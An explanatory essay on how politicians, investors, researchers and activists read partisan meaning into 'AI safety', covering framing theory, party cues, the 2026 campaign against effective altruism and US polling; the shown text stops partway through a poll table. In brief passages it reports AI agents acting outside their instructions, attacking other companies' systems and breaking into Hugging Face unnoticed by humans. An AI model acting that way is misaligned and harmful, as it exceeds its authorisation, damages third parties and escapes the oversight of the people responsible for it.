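# How Different Audiences Read Political Meaning into Talk of AI Safety

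## Political meaning, framing and party cues

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Scientists, company executives, campaigners and legislators all talk about it in public, and listeners often place them on a political side whether or not they meant to take one. Listeners can infer a side from the policy a speaker proposes, from who else supports it, or from a single word in a headline. Political scientists and psychologists developed the concepts for studying this in research on older subjects, such as affirmative action, epidemics and trade. Most of their research is American and much of it assumes two parties, but political sides are harder to define in countries with more parties.

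### Three senses of "political"

Talk is political in substance when it concerns what governments should do or who should hold power. It is partisan when it divides people by the party they support. It is coded when a word or topic leads listeners to infer which side the speaker is on, whatever the speaker is proposing. In everyday English, people use "political" for all three, so two people who disagree about whether a remark was political can both be right if they are using the word in different senses.

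A treaty forbidding its signatories to let AI systems launch nuclear weapons would be political in substance, because it would bind governments and concern the use of force. Yet if both American parties backed it, a voter's party would not predict the voter's opinion of it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) found similarly broad support in both parties for AI regulation in American state legislatures, even for kinds of regulation that looked likely to cause a fight. The study surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and followed the debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Its evidence is limited because only about 2% of the legislators contacted replied, and it chose its cases from bills that had passed, which probably favors agreement. It still shows that legislators can regulate AI without splitting by party.

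Conversely, Americans divide by party over whether human activity is warming the planet, although this is a factual question and no answer to it settles what a government should do. The Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, cites Gallup polls in which the gap between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who worry a great deal about climate change grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017. It also notes a similar division over what causes the warming.

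Coding needs neither a policy nor a party split. Take an engineer who reports that a facial recognition system makes more mistakes on some faces than on others. She has proposed nothing. But according to research that Jacobson and colleagues review, left-leaning news outlets are more likely to stress the risks of facial recognition, while right-leaning outlets are more likely to promote its security benefits and to warn of abuse by authoritarian governments abroad. A listener used to that coverage might well put the engineer on the left, and might have put her on the right had she talked about police cameras in China. (That listeners draw this inference is a guess from the coverage, which is all that the research measured.)

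Avoiding a coded word also carries risks. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) takes up the sociologist William Gamson's observation about the term "affirmative action" that once a term is widely accepted, a speaker who uses a different one risks losing credibility or not being understood.

### Party cues

A party cue is information about which party or politician backs a position. Listeners use it as a shortcut to forming their own view. Few voters will read a bill on AI testing, but they can form an opinion of it if they hear that their governor supports it and that the other party's leader calls it a job killer. A coded word gives listeners less information but can have a similar effect, because they guess the party from the vocabulary and then react to the guess.

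Tappin and McKay's *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026) reports two large experiments in which giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder did not do so by itself. That makes sense, since someone who knows only who supports a bill has little else to judge it by. If the finding carries over to AI, where most proposals are new and technical, party cues should matter a good deal once they exist.

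Jacobson and colleagues attribute the early bipartisan agreement on AI in the states partly to the absence of established cues. They list four things that can set off a partisan reaction: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who argues for it, and which existing policy area it falls under. The policy area affects who deals with a rule. A rule about algorithms that set insurance prices goes to the legislators, regulators and lobbyists who already deal with insurance, while a rule about algorithms in policing goes to people who have been fighting about policing for decades. Jacobson and colleagues call the deliberate search for a friendlier area "subsystem shopping". They report that opportunities for it shrank after 2022, as AI became attached to subjects already identified with one party or the other and as lobbying became better organized.

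### Politicization, polarization and salience

Salience is how much weight people give an issue relative to others, for instance when they vote. Politicization is the process by which an issue becomes openly disputed in politics. Polarization is a widening gap between the views of opposing political groups. Newspapers tend to use "politicization" and "polarization" as synonyms, but the difference matters when judging whether AI safety "has become political".

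In *Reacting to the politicization of trade policy*, Dür, Hamilton and De Bièvre (2023) treat a policy as politicized when it is both highly salient and highly contested. By contested, they mean that opponents have mobilized against it. Vaccine mandates during the coronavirus pandemic were both. The response to a flood is salient, but there is little dispute about what to do. In their judgment, citizen groups and experts contest autonomous weapons, but the wider public pays little attention to them. A routine government purchase is neither salient nor contested.

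By that definition, an issue can be politicized without dividing the parties. Suppose a plan to license AI companies fills the news for months, with marches for and against, and half of Republicans and half of Democrats oppose it. The plan is thoroughly politicized, but the gap between the parties is zero. If a year later 70% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats oppose it, the gap is 40 points and the issue has polarized, although (with parties of equal size) the number of opponents has not changed. A case from European trade policy seems closer to the first year. EU governments abandoned an anti-counterfeiting agreement in the face of what Dür and colleagues describe as broad opposition.

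Researchers who study news coverage also measure politicization and polarization separately, though they define politicization differently. Chinn, Hart and Soroka, in *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017*, call coverage politicized when politicians feature more and scientists less, and polarized when Democrats and Republicans discuss the subject in markedly different language. Climate coverage in major American newspapers became more politicized and more polarized over those three decades. In *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage*, Hart, Chinn and Soroka (2020) found that television network news in the first months of the pandemic featured scientists about as much as politicians but was still highly polarized. So coverage can be high on one measure without being equally high on the other. Newspaper coverage of both subjects was high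 on both, however, and it would be rash to assume that an issue can stay in open dispute for long in the United States without the parties taking opposing sides.

Polarization can mean that opinions drift apart, or that people come to dislike and distrust the other side, which political scientists call affective polarization. The review protocol *Polarization and health-related behaviours and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that opinions can drift apart without this dislike. For a speaker on AI safety, the dislike may matter more, since listeners who distrust the side the speaker seems to be on may never consider the argument.

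### What people mean by "AI safety"

By "AI safety", some speakers mean preventing catastrophes, such as a system that its makers cannot control, a weapon that kills on a large scale or, at the extreme, human extinction. Others include harms that AI already does to people, such as discrimination in hiring or policing, loss of privacy, and damage to children who use chatbots. Engineers often mean that a product works reliably and resists tampering. Officials may think first of keeping dangerous capabilities away from hostile states.

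These meanings overlap, and many people hold several at once. Problems arise when a speaker uses "safety" for only one of them. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to reserving the word for the risk of extinction, because that implies that a biased law enforcement system is not a safety issue for the people it affects. They consider the alternatives little better. "Ethics" is misleading because concern for distant generations is itself an ethical position. "Long term" may well be wrong about the timing, and it flatters those who use it by implying that they are farsighted. "Misalignment" can be a euphemism, as when someone applies it to a program that wrongly causes a person to lose a job.

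People interpret "safety" differently because the word does not specify the danger, so listeners have to supply it. Entman describes how people process a message through schemata, clusters of ideas already stored in memory, and so can miss an idea even when the text stresses it. A civil-rights lawyer and an army officer who hear the same call for AI safety may think of different dangers, each already associated with a policy area and with political parties before anyone mentioned AI.

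When a speaker doesn't mention a risk, listeners may also infer that the speaker considers it less important. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who work on AI's harms criticized the letter, saying it focused too much on speculative risks and ignored the harm AI companies were already causing.

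### Two kinds of framing

Framing means presenting a matter so that some considerations stand out more than others. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes two kinds of framing effect. In an equivalency framing effect, people change their preferences when they see the same facts in different but logically equivalent words. In an emphasis framing effect, a speaker emphasizes certain considerations, and people base their opinions on them.

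The classic equivalency experiment is by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a program with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% took the certain option. A second group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first program, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group took the certain option.

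Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss of the same size matters less. Saving 200 people therefore feels worth more than a third of saving 600, so people prefer the sure rescue to the gamble. The death of 400 likewise feels worse than two-thirds of the death of 600, so they prefer the gamble. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.) Changing the wording from lives saved to deaths moves the reference point from "everyone dies" to "nobody dies", which reverses the preference.

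When speakers on AI safety reword a message, they are mostly doing emphasis framing. To frame, as Entman defines it, is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text. (Salience here means how noticeable a piece of information is, not how much an issue weighs in an election.) A frame can do up to four things: define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. Entman thinks that what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes. In one of his examples, from American surveys about AIDS, a majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

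The two effects reflect differently on the listener. Someone who prefers a program when told it will save 200 of 600 people, but rejects it when told 400 of the 600 will die, is being inconsistent. Someone who becomes more supportive of mandatory testing after hearing about public health has been given a reason, possibly a good one. Frames also do not work on everyone, and Entman acknowledges that a committed civil libertarian might reject the testing however the question was worded.

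### One proposal in four versions

The sentence "Frontier AI models should pass mandatory safety tests" performs only the last of a frame's four functions, recommending a remedy. It leaves out what might go wrong and who would be to blame. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The rewrites below are invented examples.

| Emphasis | Wording | What the tests would look for |
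|---|---|---|
| National security | Frontier AI models should pass mandatory safety tests, so that hostile states cannot turn American technology against American power grids. | Help with cyberattacks and weapons; weak protection against theft |
| Child protection | Frontier AI models should pass mandatory safety tests before companies offer them to children as friends. | Sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, missing age checks |
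| Corporate power | Frontier AI models should pass mandatory safety tests, because a handful of rich companies should not grade their own work. | Whatever an independent examiner thinks fit |
| Extinction | Frontier AI models should pass mandatory safety tests, because a system that escapes human control could kill everyone. | Deception, resistance to shutdown, ability to act unsupervised |

The national-security version of the AI safety argument adds a foreign enemy as the cause of the danger. It presents American companies as assets to protect and omits what their products do to their own customers. Opponents can also use this version to argue against safety tests, since people who fear a rival state may fear that tests will slow the United States down.

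When the sentence mentions children, the victim is specific and almost nobody will argue for the other side. But a small, cheap model can harm a lonely thirteen-year-old just as the most advanced one can, so a listener who accepts the argument has no particular reason to limit the tests to frontier models. The sentence also no longer mentions weapons or loss of control.

The corporate-power version is mostly a moral judgment about who should not run the tests, and it doesn't explain what the tests are for. A reader could agree with all of it while believing that AI is harmless and that its owners are too powerful.

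Framing AI safety around extinction gives the issue the highest possible stakes, but it relies on a prediction that many people reject. It also leaves out people whom AI harms in lesser ways. And it makes testing seem too weak a remedy, since a listener who believes that a product might kill everyone may wonder why the speaker wants to test it rather than ban it.

These are emphasis frames, so a speaker who switches between them changes the claim as well as the tone, and could end up with a different law. Equivalency frames would state the same proposal in different words, such as "the law should forbid untested models" and "the law should not allow untested models". Even this kind of rewording may change people's answers. In American surveys from the 1970s that Druckman cites, 44 to 48% of respondents would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it.

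The security version may be right-coded and the corporate-power version left-coded, but both labels are hypotheses until someone tests the sentences on real listeners. The news patterns described above give some support for the first label, and the second is plausible. The original and all four versions keep the word "mandatory". A speaker can choose which danger to mention, but removing that word would change the proposal. The proposal is political in substance because it involves government compulsion, on which the American parties have long differed. In the opinion research that Jacobson and colleagues review, Democrats appear more supportive of government regulation of AI.

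## How different audiences read the words "AI safety"

Someone who hears a call for AI safety has to guess which danger the speaker means and why the speaker is raising it. Guesses about motive cause most of the hostility. A venture capitalist may suspect that a large company is trying to shut out competitors, while a researcher who studies discrimination may suspect that a rich movement is changing the subject. Most of the evidence comes from American public figures, so it is a better guide to how prominent members of an audience interpret the term than to how other members do.

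### The technology right

Effective accelerationists ("e/acc") want AI to advance as fast as possible because they expect it to improve medicine, raise living standards and take over unpleasant work. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions, distinguishes them from the technology right, which shares their optimism but is more nationalist. Leading figures on the technology right include David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Both groups hear "AI safety" as a demand to slow down, and the technology right adds that slowing down means losing to China.

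Sacks has made this case for longer than most. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) is an admiring account of his campaign against the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 he said on the *All-In* podcast that mass unemployment and a superintelligence beyond human control were "legitimate things to worry about", but he complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exaggerated them in pursuit of an "agenda". By August 2026 he was attacking a proposal for a regulator modeled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. He said models would wait in line for tests before release and China would win in the meantime.

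However, Sacks has his own worry about losing control of AI. Speaking about Anthropic, he has said that training a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, looks like "a recipe for Frankenstein".

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defense software company Palantir, reads "AI safety" as a political program. According to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), he compared it to Marxism-Leninism. In his account, both have a vanguard that claims to know the future, which Marxist-Leninists considered inevitable and AI safety advocates consider probable, and both conclude that a few enlightened people must restrict everyone else for their own good.

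"Doomer", the usual insult for people who give such warnings, is a loose label. The Dossier, a website hostile to AI safety, applies it both to activists who want to halt AI and to Anthropic, which builds AI. In its view, they share a belief that the right people should be in charge. Someone who learns the label this way will not expect the activists and the company to disagree about anything important.

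### Conservatives who want limits

On the populist right, "AI safety" can sound like a way to restrain companies its members already distrust. Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson are suspicious mainly of the companies, and they worry about jobs, children, religious values and the technology industry's political power. In September 2026 Bannon joined Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, at a conference in Washington to call for restrictions on AI. Bannon agrees with the technology right that China is an enemy, but he does not accept this as a reason to hurry. "So why are we letting the Chinese Communist Party drive us?" he asked in a speech quoted by Texas Public Radio. He wants to slow development, create a national regulator and cut China off from American AI technology.

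Other conservatives base their caution about AI on conservatism itself. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, a column in The American Conservative, argues that people who want to conserve their institutions and way of life should be wary of any swift and radical change, including AI.

In *The Left Is Right About AI*, Andrew Day, a senior editor at The American Conservative, admits to agreeing with Ezra Klein, a liberal *New York Times* columnist he usually attacks. Day describes having to overcome a party cue, since Klein's record leads him to expect that anything Klein promotes will become left-wing dogma within a few years. He agrees anyway because AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) have already acted outside their instructions and attacked other companies' systems, and because so much physical infrastructure now depends on software. He also has a partisan reason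 for wanting conservatives to take part. If the danger turns out to be real, he does not want left-wingers to have devised all the known solutions.

Day rejects the idea that a conservative must dismiss the worry, but he concedes in his headline that it now belongs to the left. He also reports that the magazine's executive director disagrees with him. People like Day may matter more than one would expect of such a small group. Bristow and colleagues borrow the term "surprising validators" for people who hold a view that others do not expect from their side and so help each group understand the other. A society has fewer such people when it sorts itself more neatly into camps.

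### Progressives and left-wing skeptics

Progressives who worry about corporate power tend to hear "AI safety" as a question about who will control the technology. Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, a treaty with China, and an immediate pause until scientists have established clear safety rules. David Sirota, an investigative journalist who used to write Sanders's speeches, focuses more on who holds power. In *I Challenged DON’T LOOK UP’s Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*, Shapira asked him about the risk that AI escapes control. Sirota agreed that it should be "front of mind", but said he was "ultimately" not a doomer. He was angry about the Trump administration's attempts to deregulate AI and to block other regulation of it, saying, "I think that's insane." He distrusts the officials and companies who want no rules more than the people who warn of catastrophe.

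A different part of the left thinks that AI works much less well than its makers claim. To these skeptics, a warning that a product could take over the world is an advertisement for it, since only an extraordinary product could do that. The phrases that Bristow and colleagues collect from them include "spicy autocorrect" for large language models and "criti-hype" for talk of extinction, meaning criticism that repeats the industry's boasts as warnings. The skeptics suspect that people who give such warnings are either promoting AI or have believed the industry's marketing.

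They have a point about incentives, and Bristow and colleagues accept that the extinction story has commercial value. But these critics' view of the technology is out of date. In 2026, swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, without alerting any human. Those break-ins do not show that AI could end humanity, but the systems that carried them out can no longer seriously be described as "autocorrect".

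### AI ethics researchers

Researchers in AI ethics study harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring systems, mass surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Among the best known is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models. Many AI ethics researchers hear "AI safety" as the name of a rival field that takes money and attention from theirs.

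Bristow and colleagues describe the grievances on both sides, but warn that these descriptions are stereotypes. Ethics researchers object that the people who worry about extinction are mostly highly educated white men from a few elite institutions, who fear a catastrophe for everyone because other harms will not reach them. One critic wrote that AI would probably harm such elites only after it had harmed everyone else. Ethics researchers also accuse the safety field of hijacking the conversation with regulators and helping companies recruit. Some trace the whole field to a family of ideologies they abbreviate as TESCREAL. The "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, whose donors have funded much AI safety work.

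Safety researchers complain in turn that ethics researchers dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI with insults instead of arguments. If that risk is real, safety researchers say, fixing only biased algorithms is like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Some have called the ethics field's concerns politically one-sided "pet issues".

Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel between safety and ethics researchers to one factual disagreement. Safety researchers generally think people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. This affects how urgent each side finds the problem and whether it believes the other is sincere. They also differ in values, since safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics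 researchers give priority to people who are badly off now. Yet both sides think technology companies do not take their responsibilities seriously, and both support many of the same policies.

The two fields can look like one to a hostile outsider. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" and, a few minutes later, image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. The first remark was about caution over powerful AI, while the second was about companies' attempts to make AI output more diverse, which is much closer to the concerns of ethics researchers. A listener could easily have taken both remarks as the same complaint.

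### The AI safety community

People who work on AI safety mostly take the words literally, as the name of a technical and political job that someone has to do before it is too late. They reserve their suspicion for colleagues. Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a treaty to pause frontier AI. She told Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." People inside the community also accuse one another of regulatory capture. Elmore said that what Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read blogger on AI risk, does is the definition of it.

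Others disagree with her about where to work. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems follow human aims), puts the chance of human extinction above 10% and has stayed at the company. People in AI safety argue publicly about whether the leading safety-minded company should exist, and critics who describe AI safety as one coordinated movement have to account for that disagreement.

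### Four suspicions and the replies to them

**Censorship.** Social media companies' "Trust and Safety" departments first removed dangerous material, and later also removed posts they judged to be misinformation. The Dossier infers that AI companies' safety teams will similarly restrict what models may write, and that the public will have even less chance to object. The image generators are probably the best evidence for this suspicion, because they showed that developers' social aims can distort what a model produces. Companies also visibly decide what their models refuse to discuss.

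Testing whether a model can help attack a power grid has nothing to do with anyone's opinions. Vance himself drew a similar line in Paris, between stopping a predator from reaching a child online and stopping an adult from reading an opinion. Even The Dossier concedes that some safety work addresses genuine concerns. This argument works for narrow rules but is weaker for a law that requires developers to prevent "harm" without defining it.

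Some audiences hear talk of AI safety as an attempt at **regulatory capture**, in which an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage. They infer this from who is asking for the rules. Vance told his audience to be wary "when a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations". He pointed to the European Union's data protection law, under which small firms face heavy legal costs and some block European users. Anthropic fits the suspicion well because it is preparing to sell shares to the public, its models are closed, and it competes with companies that give models away. The conservative radio host Erickson, in *The Resurgent Doomers*, called the safety panic "regulatory capture dressed up as the apocalypse".

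Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, so the most worried employees have to resign to speak. A company that used fear of extinction as marketing would want them to talk. This answers the charge of marketing better than the charge of regulatory capture, because a company could want favorable rules and still want to control what its staff tell reporters, especially before a share sale.

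The industry's divisions are a stronger reply. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, helped found a political fund that opposes candidates who favor regulation. He would have little reason to do this if regulation plainly favored companies like his. Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on its terms, such as whether it exempts small developers. A self-interested warning can still be true, as Day argues when he calls the attacks on Amodei ad hominem.

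Critics who see AI safety as an effective altruist (EA) project start from real financial and personal connections, infer a shared ideology from them, and then infer a plan. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, writes that Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* reports that Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in the movement, once shared a home with Dario Amodei and is now married to his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency trader who promoted EA and went to prison for fraud, was an early investor in Anthropic.

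Both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists, although Anthropic has an obvious interest in keeping its distance. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, makes a better argument in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He says the movement now emphasizes AI safety most, but has for years given much more of its money to global health and development. People with very different politics, including Bannon, have also come to worry about AI. Effective altruism has undoubtedly shaped the field, and some of its supporters are proud of that. Its influence helps explain why certain people started worrying early, but it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

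Some people hear "AI safety" as a case for government control, because anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone can justify almost any power to stop it. Sankar has argued, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, that effective altruists are trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. The suspicion is partly correct, since mandatory tests, licenses and bans all require government power, and few safety advocates would deny this. They can answer that without rules, a handful of companies will control the technology instead. Trump's alternative also involves the government, since he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

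### From Paris to the memo

Vance opened his speech at an international AI summit on February 11, 2025, by saying, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He noted that safety had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier, and said his own subject was opportunity. His speech included both the censorship and capture readings. He also associated safety with Europe, whose rules on data and online content he attacked at length. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over the technology. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of "European-style, risk-averse, speech-limiting"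 regulation.

In August 2025, while still at the White House, Sacks declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Today Headline's *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* sets out his reasoning. He said doomers had expected one model to improve itself suddenly and leave all the others behind, whereas the leading models were close together and kept overtaking one another. This was a fair argument against that particular prediction, but it does not address the possibility that several competing models could all be dangerous. In October he turned from evidence to motive and accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

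On September 8, 2026, a 27-year-old British researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He posted that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that the post was viewed more than 170 million times. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings in 2024 and in February 2026, but far fewer people noticed. By September, though, the public had spent a summer reading about AI agents that their makers could not contain. Within days, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed support.

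The hostile reading of Coxon appeared almost as fast. Two days after he resigned, the conservative site Townhall published Bolt's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), whose full headline includes the claim that the story had become "a Lot More Complicated". Critics saw a coordinated plot to win regulations that would favor the biggest companies. But in an interview for Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon said he had decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. Those people quickly amplified his post, and some of the nonprofits involved have funders connected to EA. He therefore had organized help after making his decision, but that doesn't amount to a plot.

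The following week, the federal government joined in. Trump called the fear of AI taking over a "hoax". A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, a senior defense official, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The movement's politics made it a convenient target. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey of its members in which 70% leaned left, and mentions that some have advocated open borders.

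Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy of a memo and described it on September 24 in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The memo's author claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". Some effective altruists do take shrimp welfare seriously. The memo lists Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network, under the label "The Anthropic knot". It also mentions abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but doesn't directly tie any of these to Dario Amodei.

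The memo circulated inside the White House, but a political adviser to Trump who does not work there wrote it. Later accounts often call it "a White House memo", which is not quite right. The memo is good evidence of what some of Trump's allies wanted officials to think, but weaker evidence of official policy.

The memo shifts the dispute from technical risk to the kind of people who worry about it. Someone who knows nothing about AI but has firm views on abortion or immigration can now pick a side. Curi and Caputo also report that Trump's circle sees Anthropic as full of Biden-era liberals and strange Californians. Dislike of effective altruism crosses party lines, however. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety was "bullshit".

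### Did industry promote the backlash?

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) makes the most detailed case that it did. Tyler Johnston used AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attack on AI safety. He sorted their posts into nine lines of argument, such as calling EA a "doomer cult" and linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine were in use before Coxon's resignation, and the use of each rose sharply right after it. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, to Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm, or to political groups that the industry supports.

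Johnston is a partisan in the dispute. He favors regulation and describes the motives of the people he studied as "less-than-pure". But he acknowledges that well-funded groups do promote the message of AI risk, that some of the most prolific posters against it had no known link to industry, and that a few were on the left.

His method limits the conclusion more than his sympathies do. He looked for accounts that were pushing the story and then asked who they were. This can show that people with a financial interest were among the loudest voices, but not how much of the backlash they produced or whether anyone coordinated them. An unplanned reaction would also rise suddenly after a post with 170 million views.

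Two writers with other politics share his suspicion, though neither offers data like Johnston's. The column in The American Conservative on constraining AI calls the White House's quick agreement on a story about EA much less organic than the alarm it answered. According to the notes to Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Wright complained in May 2026, months before Coxon resigned, that a pro-AI lobby was smearing Sanders and two AI researchers as stooges of China.

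Officials seem to have run part of the campaign openly, and accounts with industry ties seem to have helped spread it, but no one has proved that the industry directed it centrally. By that September, Sacks had already been making most of its arguments for over a year. It is doubtful that they persuaded the public, because Forlini reports that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the campaign began.

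### Readings outside the United States

China's government dismissed the American executives' warnings in September 2026 as "fearmongering", almost the same word Sacks had used, but probably for different reasons. Amodei's essay had combined its call for a slowdown with controls on chip exports, so an official in Beijing could reasonably hear "AI safety" as an American plan to stay ahead. Sacks took the same essay as a sign that Amodei would let China win.

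France, by contrast, sponsored a United Nations Security Council session that month at which Altman and Amodei both endorsed international safeguards, according to ABC Color. There, AI safety was a matter for diplomats and plainly political in substance. Readers abroad encountered the American quarrel over effective altruism mainly as foreign news, in articles that first had to explain what effective altruism is.

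## What surveys show about agreement and division by party

Most of the readings described so far come from politicians, investors and campaigners, and voters may not share them. In polls, Republicans and Democrats worry about AI to a similar degree but disagree more about what the United States should do about it. Nearly all of this polling is American, and most of the questions are about AI in general. Someone who tells a pollster that AI worries them may be thinking of a lost job, a faked video or a machine that nobody can control.

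### How the parties changed places

The best comparable figures over time come from Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organization. Since 2021 it has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The samples are large and well drawn. For example, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) is based on a survey of 5,023 adults from a panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of that party.

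| Year | All adults more concerned than excited | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% | Republicans +14 |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% | Republicans +14 |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% | Republicans +13 |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% | Republicans +9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% | Democrats +1 |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% | Democrats +7 |

Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known, concern rose by about 15 points in both parties. Since then it has risen 10 points among Democrats and fallen 10 points among Republicans. The partisan gap changed most between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, when Trump returned to the White House.

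But the share of Republicans who were more excited than concerned about AI barely changed, from 9% in 2023 to 10% in 2026. The share who were equally concerned and excited rose from 31% to 40%, so Republicans who stopped being mainly concerned seem to have moved to mixed feelings.

Concern rose among liberal Democrats from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Views did not change significantly among moderate or conservative Democrats, or among moderate or liberal Republicans.

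Party cues would produce a pattern like this. Committed liberals and conservatives tend to follow politics closely, so they would be the first to notice that a Republican president was promoting AI. But Republican concern had already fallen by four points in 2024, before Trump took office, so cues from his administration can't fully explain the pattern. Liberals may also have become more worried about AI's effects independently of party cues. The share of Democrats who expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share barely changed, from 70% to 68%.

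### Why some polls find a gap and others do not

In the summer of 2026, two universities published polls that seem to contradict each other on whether the parties agree about AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 58% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

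Both can be right, because the first question is about concern and the second is about policy. Annenberg's own data support this explanation. Its researchers, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19, 2026, and also asked them whether AI's effect on the country over the next ten years would be positive or negative. The parties were only 5 points apart on that question, a gap that could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

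Four other polls add to the evidence. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, political scientists at UMass Amherst, ran a nationally representative poll in April 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about American leadership in AI on June 22–28, 2026. In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the Associated Press and the research center NORC ran a poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. On September 13–15, the firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the Politico results by 2024 presidential vote, so "Republicans" and "Democrats" in the table's Politico rows mean people who voted for each party's candidate that year.

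| What respondents said | Poll | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026 | 84% | 85% | 1 |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 36% | 41% | 5 |
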